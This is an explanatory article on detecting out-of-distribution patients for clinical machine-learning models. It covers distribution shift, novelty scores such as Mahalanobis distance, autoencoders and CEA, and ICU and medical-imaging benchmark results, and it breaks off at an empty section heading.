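# Detecting out-of-distribution predictions in clinical machine learning and handling them after models are combined

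## What it means for a patient to lie outside a model's training data

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that computes the risk of a diagnosis or a future event from a patient's characteristics. Two well-known examples are EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, and QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of ischaemic heart disease or stroke (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*). Machine learning allows a wider range of inputs, such as hundreds of laboratory values or a whole X-ray. In every case, developers fit the model to records of past patients, called the training data, and clinicians then apply it to new patients.

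Some new patients resemble nobody in the training data. A patient is out-of-distribution (OOD) when their data would be very unlikely under the distribution behind the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. OOD detection means flagging such patients, preferably before anyone acts on the prediction. It is needed because, as Lu and Ishwaran (2026) observe in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, developers design most models to return predictions, not to indicate when the training data give a new case poor support. Combining several models complicates the problem because one model's confident error can outweigh the other predictions or be hidden by averaging.

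### A patient with one lung

In a fictional example, two models predict whether a hospital ward patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. The base rate among ward patients is 5%. Model A uses vital signs and laboratory values and estimates this patient's risk at 10%. Model B uses chest images and estimates it at 99%. But the patient had a lung removed some years ago, and B's training data contained no such patient. After that operation, the empty side of the chest gradually fills with fluid and looks white on an X-ray, much as it can with a collapsed lung, so B's 99% may reflect only the old surgery.

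A could still be wrong, because it has no input that records the missing lung. A person with one lung has less lung capacity in reserve, so the true risk at these vital signs may well be above 10%.

The gap between the models is easier to judge in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log-odds, the base rate of 5% is −2.94, A's estimate of 10% is −2.20 and B's estimate of 99% is +4.60. A's estimate is therefore 0.75 above the base rate and B's is 7.54 above it, about ten times as far. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them convenient for adding up evidence from different sources.

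### Why a model returns a risk for any input

What a model learns is a conditional probability, $P(Y\mid X)$: the probability of the outcome $Y$ given the inputs $X$. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, computes it as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_Kx_K)}}$$

Developers estimate $\alpha$ and the $\beta$s from the training data, but the resulting formula contains no information about how many training patients had values near $x$. Suppose each degree of temperature above 37 °C adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A fever of 39.0 °C then adds 1.0. If a nurse leaves out the decimal point and enters 390, the same term adds 176.5, and the model returns a risk that rounds to 100%.

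Neural networks behave no better by default. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that overconfidence far from the data arises in ReLU networks, a very common type in which each unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and is linear inside each one. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Inside that region, the scores for the different outcomes grow at different constant rates, so the gap between them widens without limit. The softmax, the network's final step, converts this widening gap into a probability that approaches 1. Rescaling the softmax afterwards does not help. Hein and colleagues also showed that an older design, the radial basis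 function network, returns to roughly equal probabilities far from the data, so the overconfidence comes from the architecture.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Laboratory values roughly meet this condition, at least when data-entry errors make them very large. Pixel values are bounded, so the proof does not directly cover Model B, although overconfidence on unusual images has often been reported too. *Know Your Limits* (2020) extended the concern from predicted probabilities to several popular uncertainty measures, which settle at a fixed level on OOD inputs for this type of network. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes diagnostic imaging systems that, without a separate screening step, produce spurious probabilities for images irrelevant to their task.

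### Measures of a good prediction

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If Model A is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk will deteriorate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021, *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*) cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 when its developers tested it at a public safety-net hospital.

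The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the one-lung patient stays stable, A's prediction contributes 0.10² = 0.01 and B's contributes 0.99² = 0.98. If the patient deteriorates, A's contributes 0.81 and B's contributes 0.0001.

A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. If it gave every patient on the ward a 5% risk, it could have perfect calibration and a seemingly good Brier score of 0.0475, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would not help staff decide whom to watch. All of these measures are also averages over many patients. A hospital might see three patients with one lung a year, and a model could predict wrongly for all three without any visible effect on its AUROC.

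### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Out-of-distribution (OOD) patients are called near-OOD if they differ subtly from the training data and far-OOD if they differ greatly. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested both kinds on two large American intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. For near-OOD, they split one database by a characteristic such as age, treating patients over 70 as in-distribution and everyone else as OOD. For far-OOD, they used one database as training data and drew the OOD patients from the other. They also made artificial cases by multiplying a single value by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a missing decimal point would.

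The two tasks differed greatly in difficulty. On MIMIC-IV, one detector, a network that compresses and then reconstructs each record, separated far-OOD patients from in-distribution ones with an AUROC of 0.998. On the age split, its AUROC was 0.568. The same method scored 0.500 on the age split in eICU, where the training patients came from a wider range of hospitals.

For images, the line between near-OOD and far-OOD falls elsewhere, and its position varies between papers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) counts a disease missing from the training set as near-OOD and a different type of image as far-OOD. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) studies a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The paper uses chest scans from patients with a blood clot in the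 lung as near-OOD and scans of the kidney or pancreas as far-OOD. Its best detector reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on the clot scans, so near-OOD cases can still be detectable. By either convention, the one-lung patient is near-OOD for Model B, even though a radiologist would consider the difference very large.

Near-OOD cases are also the ones a hospital should expect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) recommend testing detectors on patients whom the developers excluded by age or other fixed traits, patients whose treatment at the time put them outside the study, and patients with a new or rare disease, such as COVID-19.

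### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways,

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y),$$

and different pieces can move.

| Change | What moves | What stays fixed | Can a check on inputs detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients (covariate or case-mix shift) | How common each kind of patient is | The risk for given inputs | Yes, if the new patients differ enough |
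| Event rate (label shift) | How often the outcome occurs | What patients with and without the outcome look like | Weakly, and only across many patients |
| Relation of predictors to outcome (concept shift) | The risk for given inputs | Possibly the inputs themselves | Not if the inputs stay the same |

The mix of patients changes when, for instance, a hospital applies a model for adults to children. This can make predictions worse even if the risk for any particular set of inputs stays the same. Elayan and colleagues explain that it would not do so with unlimited data and some overlap between the two groups. With a finite sample, a model fits best for the kinds of patients most common in the training data, and the new patients may differ from them. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the assumption that the risk for given inputs is fixed, because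 an unmeasured factor, such as the missing lung for Model A, can influence both the inputs and the outcome.

A change in the event rate is harder to notice. Suppose the share of patients who deteriorate rises from 5% to 10%, but patients within each group, those who deteriorate and those who stay well, look the same as before. By Bayes' theorem, each patient's correct log-odds of deteriorating then rises by 0.75, the difference between the log-odds of the two base rates, so a patient to whom the old model gives a 10% risk should now get 19%. No individual patient looks unusual, and only a tally over many admissions could reveal that sicker-looking patients are arriving slightly more often. Finlayson and colleagues cite chest X-ray models for pneumonia that failed to generalize to hospitals with a different incidence of the disease.

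The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome can change while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. In another example from Finlayson and colleagues, a cardiovascular model began to give miscalibrated risks as statins came into wide use in England. A man of the same age, blood pressure and smoking history now had a different chance of a heart attack than before. Lu and Ishwaran state that if $P(Y\mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ does not, no detector that uses only the inputs can find the change, so detecting it requires collecting outcomes.

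In practice, these changes rarely occur separately. Finlayson and colleagues group them by cause (technology, population and behaviour), and one cause often produces several changes at once. For example, older troponin tests were positive almost only during a heart attack, while newer high-sensitivity tests are also positive in many other conditions. Switching to the newer tests changes both how often a model receives a positive result and what that result means.

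### Inside every range and still outside the data

Checking each variable against its range in the training data catches a temperature of 390, but it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

Haemoglobin and haematocrit both measure red blood cells and rise and fall together. As an illustration, we can measure each in standard deviations from its average and assume a correlation of 0.9. A patient with haemoglobin 1.5 above average and haematocrit 1.5 below is unremarkable on either test alone. But the difference between the two has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}\approx0.45$, so this patient's difference of 3 is nearly seven standard deviations from the average. A faulty blood sample is a more likely explanation than a patient who really has these values.

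Statisticians describe the extent of the training data with two shapes, the bounding box and the convex hull. The bounding box is the region where every variable is within its training range. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points, and it is generally smaller than the box. The software company SAS (2019) notes that a model can therefore be extrapolating at a point inside the box if that point lies outside the hull. When the data have gaps, even a point inside the hull can be far from any training point. If the training patients were all newborns or adults, an eight-year-old would fall inside the age range and the hull, but no training patient would be comparable.

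### Unusual does not mean wrong

OOD describes where a patient stands relative to the training data, and an OOD patient can still receive a good prediction. Lu and Ishwaran point out that a patient may be unusual only on variables unrelated to the outcome, in which case the data may still support the prediction well. A model may also extrapolate correctly because the relation it learned happens to continue. But the farther a patient is from the data, the more the prediction rests on assumptions rather than evidence. King and Zeng (2006) proved in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that inferences farther from the data depend more on the choice of model. Two models that fit past patients equally well can therefore give very different answers for a remote one, and the training data can't show which, if either, is right.

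A model can also make bad predictions for patients who resemble its training data. Someone with typical vital signs may develop a clot overnight that could not be predicted from those signs, or the meaning of a test may have changed since the model was trained, as with troponin.

On average, though, predictions are worse for unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri (2026), in the thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found poorer predictions for OOD patients both in benchmarking intensive-care units and in predicting falls. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review from January 2025, found that performance tended to drop at new hospitals, often notably. In skin imaging, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 challenge fell from 82.0% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over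 the diagnoses) on familiar data to 58.8% on more varied data, and struggled particularly with diagnoses absent from training. A flag is therefore a reason to look again at a prediction, but it is weak evidence about the direction or size of any error. Detectors can also miss harmful cases. *CURE-OOD* (2026) reports that changes in scanner settings made cancer survival predictions notably worse and that mainstream detectors could fail on the same task.

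### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the case for "I don't know"

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, while aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more data of the same kind. Model B's uncertainty about the one-lung patient should be epistemic, since images from a few hundred such patients would reduce it. If ten of a hundred patients with identical vital signs and laboratory values will deteriorate, more records of the same variables would give a more precise estimate of the 10% risk but would not show which ten, so the uncertainty about which patients will deteriorate is aleatoric. A new variable, such as surgical history, might reveal which ones.

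Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, illustrated how a single risk figure can hide how unstable the estimate is. They fitted a logistic regression to each of 1,000 random resamples of a heart-disease dataset. Two patients had similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across the models was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. Kompa and colleagues would flag the less stable estimate and gather more information before making a decision.

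They argue more broadly that medical models should be able to abstain by returning "I don't know", as a physician with an unusual case asks a colleague. They noted that four of the most cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to do so. They describe abstention as a signal that a human should take another look, and the clinician can still see the model's number. In one of their examples, which is similar to the one-lung patient, a model that locates organs on a scan should be highly uncertain about a person whose organs are mirror-reversed. But the results of Hein and colleagues and of *Know Your Limits* give good reason to doubt that an ordinary classifier will report that uncertainty unprompted, so a separate check on the inputs is worth having.

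Statisticians have long warned against extrapolating from a regression. Brooks (1988), in *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model*, offered a simple procedure that uses the convex hull to tell interpolation from extrapolation. *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* later extended a related boundary, which the statistician Cook had devised for linear regression, to a broader family of models used in ecology. The reject option, a rule that lets a machine decline to classify when a guess would do more harm than a refusal, comes from pattern recognition; Kompa and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Their paper was part of a push around 2020 to apply both lines of work to medicine.

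For the one-lung patient, the hospital first scores how unlike B's training data the chest image is, then estimates how unsure each model is. It needs a threshold for acting on those numbers and a test of whether the check works. It then measures how far B moves the combined prediction away from A's 10% and identifies what in the image is responsible. Staff need these results to decide how much to discount B, or whether to withhold the prediction and pass the case to a named person. Once the system is in daily use, they also have to keep comparing its predictions with outcomes, because some shifts can't be detected any other way.

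## Scoring how unlike the training data a patient is

A novelty score rises as a patient's data become less like the training data. Every method compares the new patient with a set of reference patients who count as ordinary, so choosing those patients comes before choosing a formula.

### Choosing reference patients and variables

The reference patients should come from the population used to train the prediction model, with the same exclusions. If the developers left out children but the reference set includes them, a child will get a low novelty score even though the model was trained on none. For their intensive-care benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues kept adults who stayed at least 48 hours. They excluded anyone with an unknown discharge status or a missing value in the chosen variables, which left 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV.

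Including more variables in the score creates more chances to flag a patient for something unrelated to the outcome, but using only the model's own inputs may leave out what makes the patient unusual. Model A's inputs, for example, don't record the missing lung. A field for past operations would record it, and a one-line rule on that field would be more reliable than any of the scores below.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues summarized each variable's repeated measurements with six statistics (mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, skewness and number of observations) over each of seven time windows, giving 42 numbers per variable. The number of observations depends partly on ward routine, so a score that includes it can rise because a new hospital takes blood less often, even if its patients are similar.

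A hospital can't refuse to score every patient who lacks a lactate result, even though dropping incomplete records makes a benchmark cleaner. The usual alternatives are to fill in a plausible value or to add a yes-or-no variable for whether staff took the measurement. This variable is often informative because doctors order some tests mainly when they are worried. Filling in values can distort the score, by an amount that is easy to calculate for the Mahalanobis distance below.

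Finally, the detector needs some patients whom the developers held out when they trained the prediction model, to show what scores ordinary new patients get. A network fits its training patients more closely than new ones, so its internal values for training patients are a poor guide to its values for new patients. Nearest-neighbour scores are also misleading for the reference patients, because each one is at distance zero from itself.

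A random held-out sample may still be too easy. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied models that read a labelled table alongside each new row and predict without retraining. When they replaced ordinary test rows from groups in the table (such as users or regions) with ordinary rows from groups absent from it, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points across six tasks. They propose leaving out some groups, scoring those groups' rows against the remaining ones, and using these scores as the reference for new rows. Their tables were not specifically clinical, but a developer with data from several hospitals could do the same by leaving out one hospital at a time.

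### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient is from the average, taking into account how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. Its square is

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is the patient's list of values, $\mu$ is the list of averages in the reference set and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds each variable's variance and each pair's covariance. For two standardized variables with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

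$$D^2=\frac{x_1^2-2\rho x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. A patient at (1.5, 1.5) has a squared distance of 0.9/0.36 = 2.5, and a patient at (1.5, −1.5) has a squared distance of 8.1/0.36 = 22.5. Each value is ordinary on its own, and both patients are the same straight-line distance, 2.12, from the average. The squared distances differ because reference patients vary much more in the direction where both variables rise together (standard deviation 1.34) than in the direction where one rises as the other falls (0.45). The first patient is therefore 1.6 standard deviations from the average, and the second is 4.7.

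If the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. With two variables, the probability of a value at least this large is $e^{-D^2/2}$, which is about 0.29 for the patient at (1.5, 1.5) and about 0.00001 for the patient at (1.5, −1.5).

Suppose a patient's first value is 1.5 and the second is missing. Filling in the average, 0, gives $D^2=6.25$ and a tail probability of 0.04, so the patient looks rather unusual only because of the filled-in value. Filling in the value that the correlation predicts, 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, gives $D^2=2.25$, the same as using the first variable alone. The tail probability for one variable is then an unremarkable 0.13.

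The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the reference patients form a single elliptical cloud. Many laboratory values are too skewed to fit this assumption, though taking logarithms often helps. Separate clusters are harder to handle. If the reference set consists of newborns and adults, the average age falls in between, and an eight-year-old can get a lower score than most of the training patients.

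A large number of variables can also hide one extreme value. With 100 independent variables, ordinary patients have an average $D^2$ of 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. One value five standard deviations from its variable's average raises $D^2$ by about 24, which is less than two standard deviations of $D^2$, so a separate range check on each variable is still useful.

### Distances to neighbours

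The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the patient to the $k$-th closest reference patient, or the average distance to the closest $k$. It does not require the data to have a particular shape, so the eight-year-old would correctly get a high score. However, it is only useful if distances between patients are meaningful. A variable with a wide numerical range will dominate the distance unless the developers standardize it, and every irrelevant variable adds noise.

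The nearest-neighbour score also overstates how unusual patients in sparse but legitimate groups are. For example, routine heart-surgery patients in a reference set might be about 0.1 from their nearest neighbours, and burns patients about 1.0 from theirs. A new burns patient at 1.0 would be typical of that group and a new heart-surgery patient at 0.5 would be atypical, but the score would rank the burns patient as more unusual.

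The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing densities:

$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{\text{average local density around the neighbours of }x}{\text{local density around }x}$$

Local density is roughly the inverse of the typical distance to the nearest $k$ patients. The new burns patient gets a factor of about 1, which is normal, and the surgical patient gets about 5. But if the reference set contains a tight cluster of faulty records, a new record with the same fault can also get a factor near 1.

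### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the record from them. Developers train it only on reference patients and measure novelty as the squared difference between a record and its reconstruction, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. This assumes that the network learns to compress familiar patterns and will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

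Reconstruction error detects values that break the usual relation between variables, but it can miss extreme values that follow it. With the two correlated variables, the simplest compression keeps one number, the position along the direction in which both variables rise together. It reconstructs (1.5, 1.5) perfectly and (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0), for an error of 4.5. But it also reconstructs (6, 6) perfectly, although that patient's squared Mahalanobis distance is 40.

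Real autoencoders are nonlinear and may reconstruct extreme records poorly, but this is not guaranteed. The amount of compression also matters, because a network that compresses too little can learn to copy almost any input, including an unusual one.

### Density models, and why density can mislead

A density model estimates how probable each combination of values is in the reference population. A normalizing flow does so by learning a reversible function $f$ that turns the patients' data into a standard normal distribution, for which the density is easy to compute. The density of the original record is then

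$$\ln p(x)=\ln p_Z(f(x))+\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $p_Z$ is the normal density and the determinant accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The novelty score is $-\ln p(x)$. Flows can fit skewed and curved data that would defeat the Mahalanobis distance, but they need more training data and have more ways to go wrong.

More fundamentally, high density does not imply that a patient is typical. With 100 independent standardized variables, the point of highest density is a patient who is exactly average on all of them. No such patient exists, since real patients have squared distances of around 100 from that point. But if the software replaces every missing value with the average, a blank record gets the best possible score.

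The same effect can make a whole group of unfamiliar patients look safer than the reference patients. If every variable in the new group varies half as much around the same average, the typical squared distance is about 25 instead of 100, and the model assigns the new group a higher density. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that this reversal can arise with images when background regions dominate their simple statistics.

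One remedy is a typicality test, which flags densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. It helps with the blank record but doesn't solve the problem in general. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested batches of rows, which should be easier to detect than single patients. On a table of Connect Four positions, likelihood and typicality tests plateaued at about a third of the OOD batches detected, while the paper's own distance measure reached 100%.

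### Raw inputs or the network's internal representation

All of these scores can use either the patient's raw data or the prediction network's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Developers often take these numbers from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Detectors that work on a trained network without retraining it are called post-hoc detectors.

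For images, the network's internal representation is usually a better choice than the raw pixel values. Shifting a chest image by a few pixels changes thousands of raw values but hardly anything of clinical interest, and a good network's representation barely changes. The common post-hoc version of the Mahalanobis distance computes the average representation for each outcome group, such as patients who died and patients who survived, then measures the new patient's distance to the nearest average.

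The drawback is that a network trained to predict one outcome may discard information that doesn't help with it. If Model B doesn't use the ribs, an unusual ribcage may not change the activations in its penultimate layer. Earlier layers may retain more information, but Anthony and colleagues cite evidence that the best layer for detecting one kind of artefact can be the worst for another.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) applied two scores based on a network's internal representations to published models for conditions such as skin cancer and Parkinson's disease. One was the Mahalanobis distance, and the other compares correlations between the network's internal values. In these early tests, both scores detected data from OOD datasets with high accuracy, whether the model used images, sound or motion, but results on harder tests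 have been less favourable.

### What the intensive-care benchmark found

The benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2025) compares seven density models, here including autoencoders and the local outlier factor, with 17 post-hoc detectors. The post-hoc detectors ran on three kinds of network that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care: a plain multilayer network, a ResNet, which adds shortcut connections between layers, and a transformer, which weighs the relations between inputs.

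The table shows the AUROC of five detectors, averaged over five runs. The in-distribution patients came from the database named in each heading. In the far-OOD columns, the OOD patients came from the other database.

| Detector | eICU: far-OOD | eICU: ethnicity | eICU: age | MIMIC-IV: far-OOD | MIMIC-IV: first care unit | MIMIC-IV: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
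| Normalizing flow | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.965 | 0.560 | 0.495 | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.553 |
| Mahalanobis, on ResNet | 0.969 | 0.584 | 0.516 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbour, on ResNet | 0.912 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.543 |

Several methods detected far-OOD patients almost perfectly. Some of that success may be because the two databases record care differently, not because the patients differ, since the inputs included how often staff took each measurement. A hospital would want to know about both kinds of difference, but would need to respond to them differently.

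Every detector failed on the age split, with none scoring above 0.517 in eICU or 0.570 in MIMIC-IV on any of the networks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the groups may overlap too much, which seems plausible because a 69-year-old's blood results can look just like a 71-year-old's. But comparing the patient's age with the cut-off of 70 would have separated the groups perfectly, so when developers know a limit of their training data, they can enforce it better with a rule than with a novelty score.

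The flow model scored perfectly on one far-OOD test but got 0.318 on a near-OOD test in which the training patients came from a cardiovascular intensive-care unit and the OOD patients from other units. A score that far below 0.5 means that the model usually gave the OOD patients the higher density. The reversal described above is one possible cause, but the benchmark doesn't establish it. The autoencoder scored 0.794 on the same patients, so the data did contain information that could help tell the two groups apart.

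Corrupted values were easier to detect. When one value was multiplied by 10, the local outlier factor was the best detector in both databases, scoring 0.844 in eICU and 0.784 in MIMIC-IV. When the value was multiplied by 1,000, it scored 0.905 and 0.869. These scores were probably not perfect partly because multiplying a zero leaves it unchanged.

Detection was generally harder in eICU than in MIMIC-IV, which covers only one hospital. This isn't necessarily a problem, because a model with more varied training data should encounter fewer truly unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues warn against applying the results to other kinds of health records, since intensive-care data are unusually detailed. Azizmalayeri's 2026 thesis still concludes that current methods catch obvious cases but struggle with subtle ones.

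### Capturing extreme activations

Some post-hoc detectors rely on the model's confidence instead of a distance. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) had already questioned whether uncertainty estimates could identify OOD patients in tabular medical data. The simplest confidence-based detector in the benchmark treats a low top probability as a sign of novelty. It scored 0.195 on the MIMIC-IV far-OOD test with a ResNet, which was more confident about the unfamiliar patients than about the familiar ones.

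Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, proposed a correction called CEA. They proved that if a network with a linear last layer becomes completely confident as an input grows without limit, at least one value (an activation) in its penultimate layer must also grow without limit. Unusually large activations are therefore a warning sign, even when the output looks reassuring. CEA adds them to an existing novelty score $f(x)$:

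$$f(x)+\lambda\,\lVert\max(k(x)-\tau,0)\rVert_2$$

Here $k(x)$ is the list of activations in the penultimate layer and $\tau$ is a cut-off. For tabular data, the cut-off is 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of the activations in held-out in-distribution patients. Activations below it contribute nothing, so ordinary patients keep almost the same score. The weight $\lambda$ puts the two parts on a similar scale and is also set using only in-distribution patients, so a hospital can tune the score without a collection of OOD patients.

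CEA helped most where overconfidence was the problem. On eICU, with a ResNet and one value multiplied by 1,000, it raised the AUROC of the top-probability detector from 0.132 to 0.936. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.936 with and without CEA, because a very large activation already increases the distance. With a transformer, which suffers less from overconfidence, the top-probability detector improved only from 0.717 to 0.735. One detector that checks correlations between activations improved from 0.068 to 0.240, which is still much worse than chance.

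Using a distance from the start may be simpler and is often reasonable for medical tables, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that distances can fail on other kinds of data. On a standard set of small photographs, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.311 against other image collections, while the top-probability detector scored 0.884. The medical tests of CEA used scaled values and patients from another database, so they don't show whether CEA helps with subtle differences such as age.

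### Images and pathology slides

The easiest imaging task is rejecting the wrong type of image, and simple methods can be enough for it. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* used 61,143 images to compare two ways of separating standard colour photographs of the retina from everything else. One method measured 39 hand-designed features, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passed them to an ensemble of decision trees. The other was a ResNet. Both had an AUROC of 1.000, but at the lowest resolution the simpler method took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, while the ResNet took 183.

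However, both methods trained on tens of thousands of non-retinal images, including brain scans, chest X-rays and dental images. They learned to tell retinal photographs from known alternatives, which is easier than recognizing something new. The non-retinal images in the external test were skin photographs and endoscopy frames, and both types had also appeared in training. A filter like this works well as a first check in an imaging system, but it offers no protection against an unfamiliar disease in the right type of image.

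For subtler differences, a detector's popularity in general computer vision is a poor guide to whether to use it. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on microscope images, surgical video and brain scans from 14 datasets, and found that results from ordinary photographs did not carry over. The tests included changes that a hospital might meet, such as smoke in the surgeon's view or a different MRI scanner. The study tuned the detectors on separate OOD images, which many hospitals won't have.

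Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial images, and found that most were worse at detecting artefacts that did not resemble the part of the image relevant to the model's task. For a model that classifies reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones. The name for this effect, "invisible gorilla", comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

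Images with different artefact colours could also have differed in other ways, so they recoloured the artefacts digitally and still found the drop. They also added squares covering 1% of the image to chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. The heart is bright on an X-ray, and the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the model, the distance detected dark squares better.

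The two-variable example helps explain this. The point (1.5, 1.5) scored so low because the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the reference data vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in artefact colour tended to lie along such directions in the network's internal representation. Across the skin-image tests, detectors that used earlier layers lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's, compared with 1.5 for detectors that used the output or penultimate layer. The best earlier-layer detectors still scored above 0.95 on colour charts whether or not the chart's colour resembled the lesion's, so a larger drop doesn't make them the worse choice overall.

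The missed artefacts can do harm, as the skin model's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 on those with black ink. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions before computing the distance narrowed the gap in detection. Training with randomly altered colours gave mixed results, and strong alterations reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 percentage points.

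*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 14,700 digital slides. The paper's own method, ZIO, starts from a foundation model, a large network that others had already trained on pathology images and text. For each diagnosis that the classifier knows, ZIO averages the model's representation of a written description with its representation of one example slide. A new slide is suspicious if it isn't similar to any of these averages.

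The classifier in the main tests distinguished the two most common types of lung cancer. ZIO's AUROC was above 0.97 for lung tissue without cancer but 0.87 for rare lung cancers, where forcing a choice between two common diagnoses would arguably do the most damage. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.72 to 0.74 on tissue without cancer and 0.80 on the rare cancers. Kahya and colleagues, who designed ZIO, found that it beat all 40 existing detectors they tried, but independent groups have yet to confirm their results.

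In their comparison, the scores also depended heavily on how the slide was represented. For pancreatic cancer slides from one collection, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.911 with a foundation model that represented the slide as a whole and 0.618 with a different one that represented it in small patches. Changing the formula while keeping the whole-slide representation usually made less difference. On the same slides, the nearest-neighbour score was 0.809.

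### Choosing a score

For a table of perhaps 10 to 50 laboratory values and vital signs, a sensible starting point is the Mahalanobis distance on suitably transformed values, plus a range check on each variable and a rule for every known exclusion. The distance is quick to compute, and staff can see which values contributed most. If the patients fall into distinct groups, the local outlier factor suits them better. An autoencoder is worth adding when there are hundreds of related variables and enough patients to train it. The benchmark gives little reason to rely on a normalizing flow alone, because its best and worst results were far apart.

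If the prediction model is a neural network, it makes sense to add the Mahalanobis distance on its internal representation, because this can reveal patients whose input values look acceptable but produce unusual activations. CEA is mainly useful for a hospital that already has a confidence-based detector and wants to fix it.

For images, developers should first filter out the wrong type of image, then measure how far each remaining image is from the training data in a model's internal representation. They should try more than one layer, and test with artefacts that look nothing like the disease as well as ones that resemble it. For pathology slides, a general foundation model may provide a better representation than a classifier trained on a few diagnoses.

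For the one-lung patient, the hospital would compute the Mahalanobis distance in Model B's internal representation. The distance might be small, because ordinary chest images probably vary a great deal in how white each lung looks, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to variation that is common in the training data. But the operation also tends to pull the heart and windpipe towards the empty side, which could move the image in a less common direction. Suppose the hospital scores 1,000 held-out images from ordinary patients and the one-lung image has a greater distance than 990 of them. That is unusual enough to deserve attention, but ten in every thousand ordinary patients would score at least as high, so whether the hospital flags the image depends on the threshold it sets.

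## Estimating how unsure the model is

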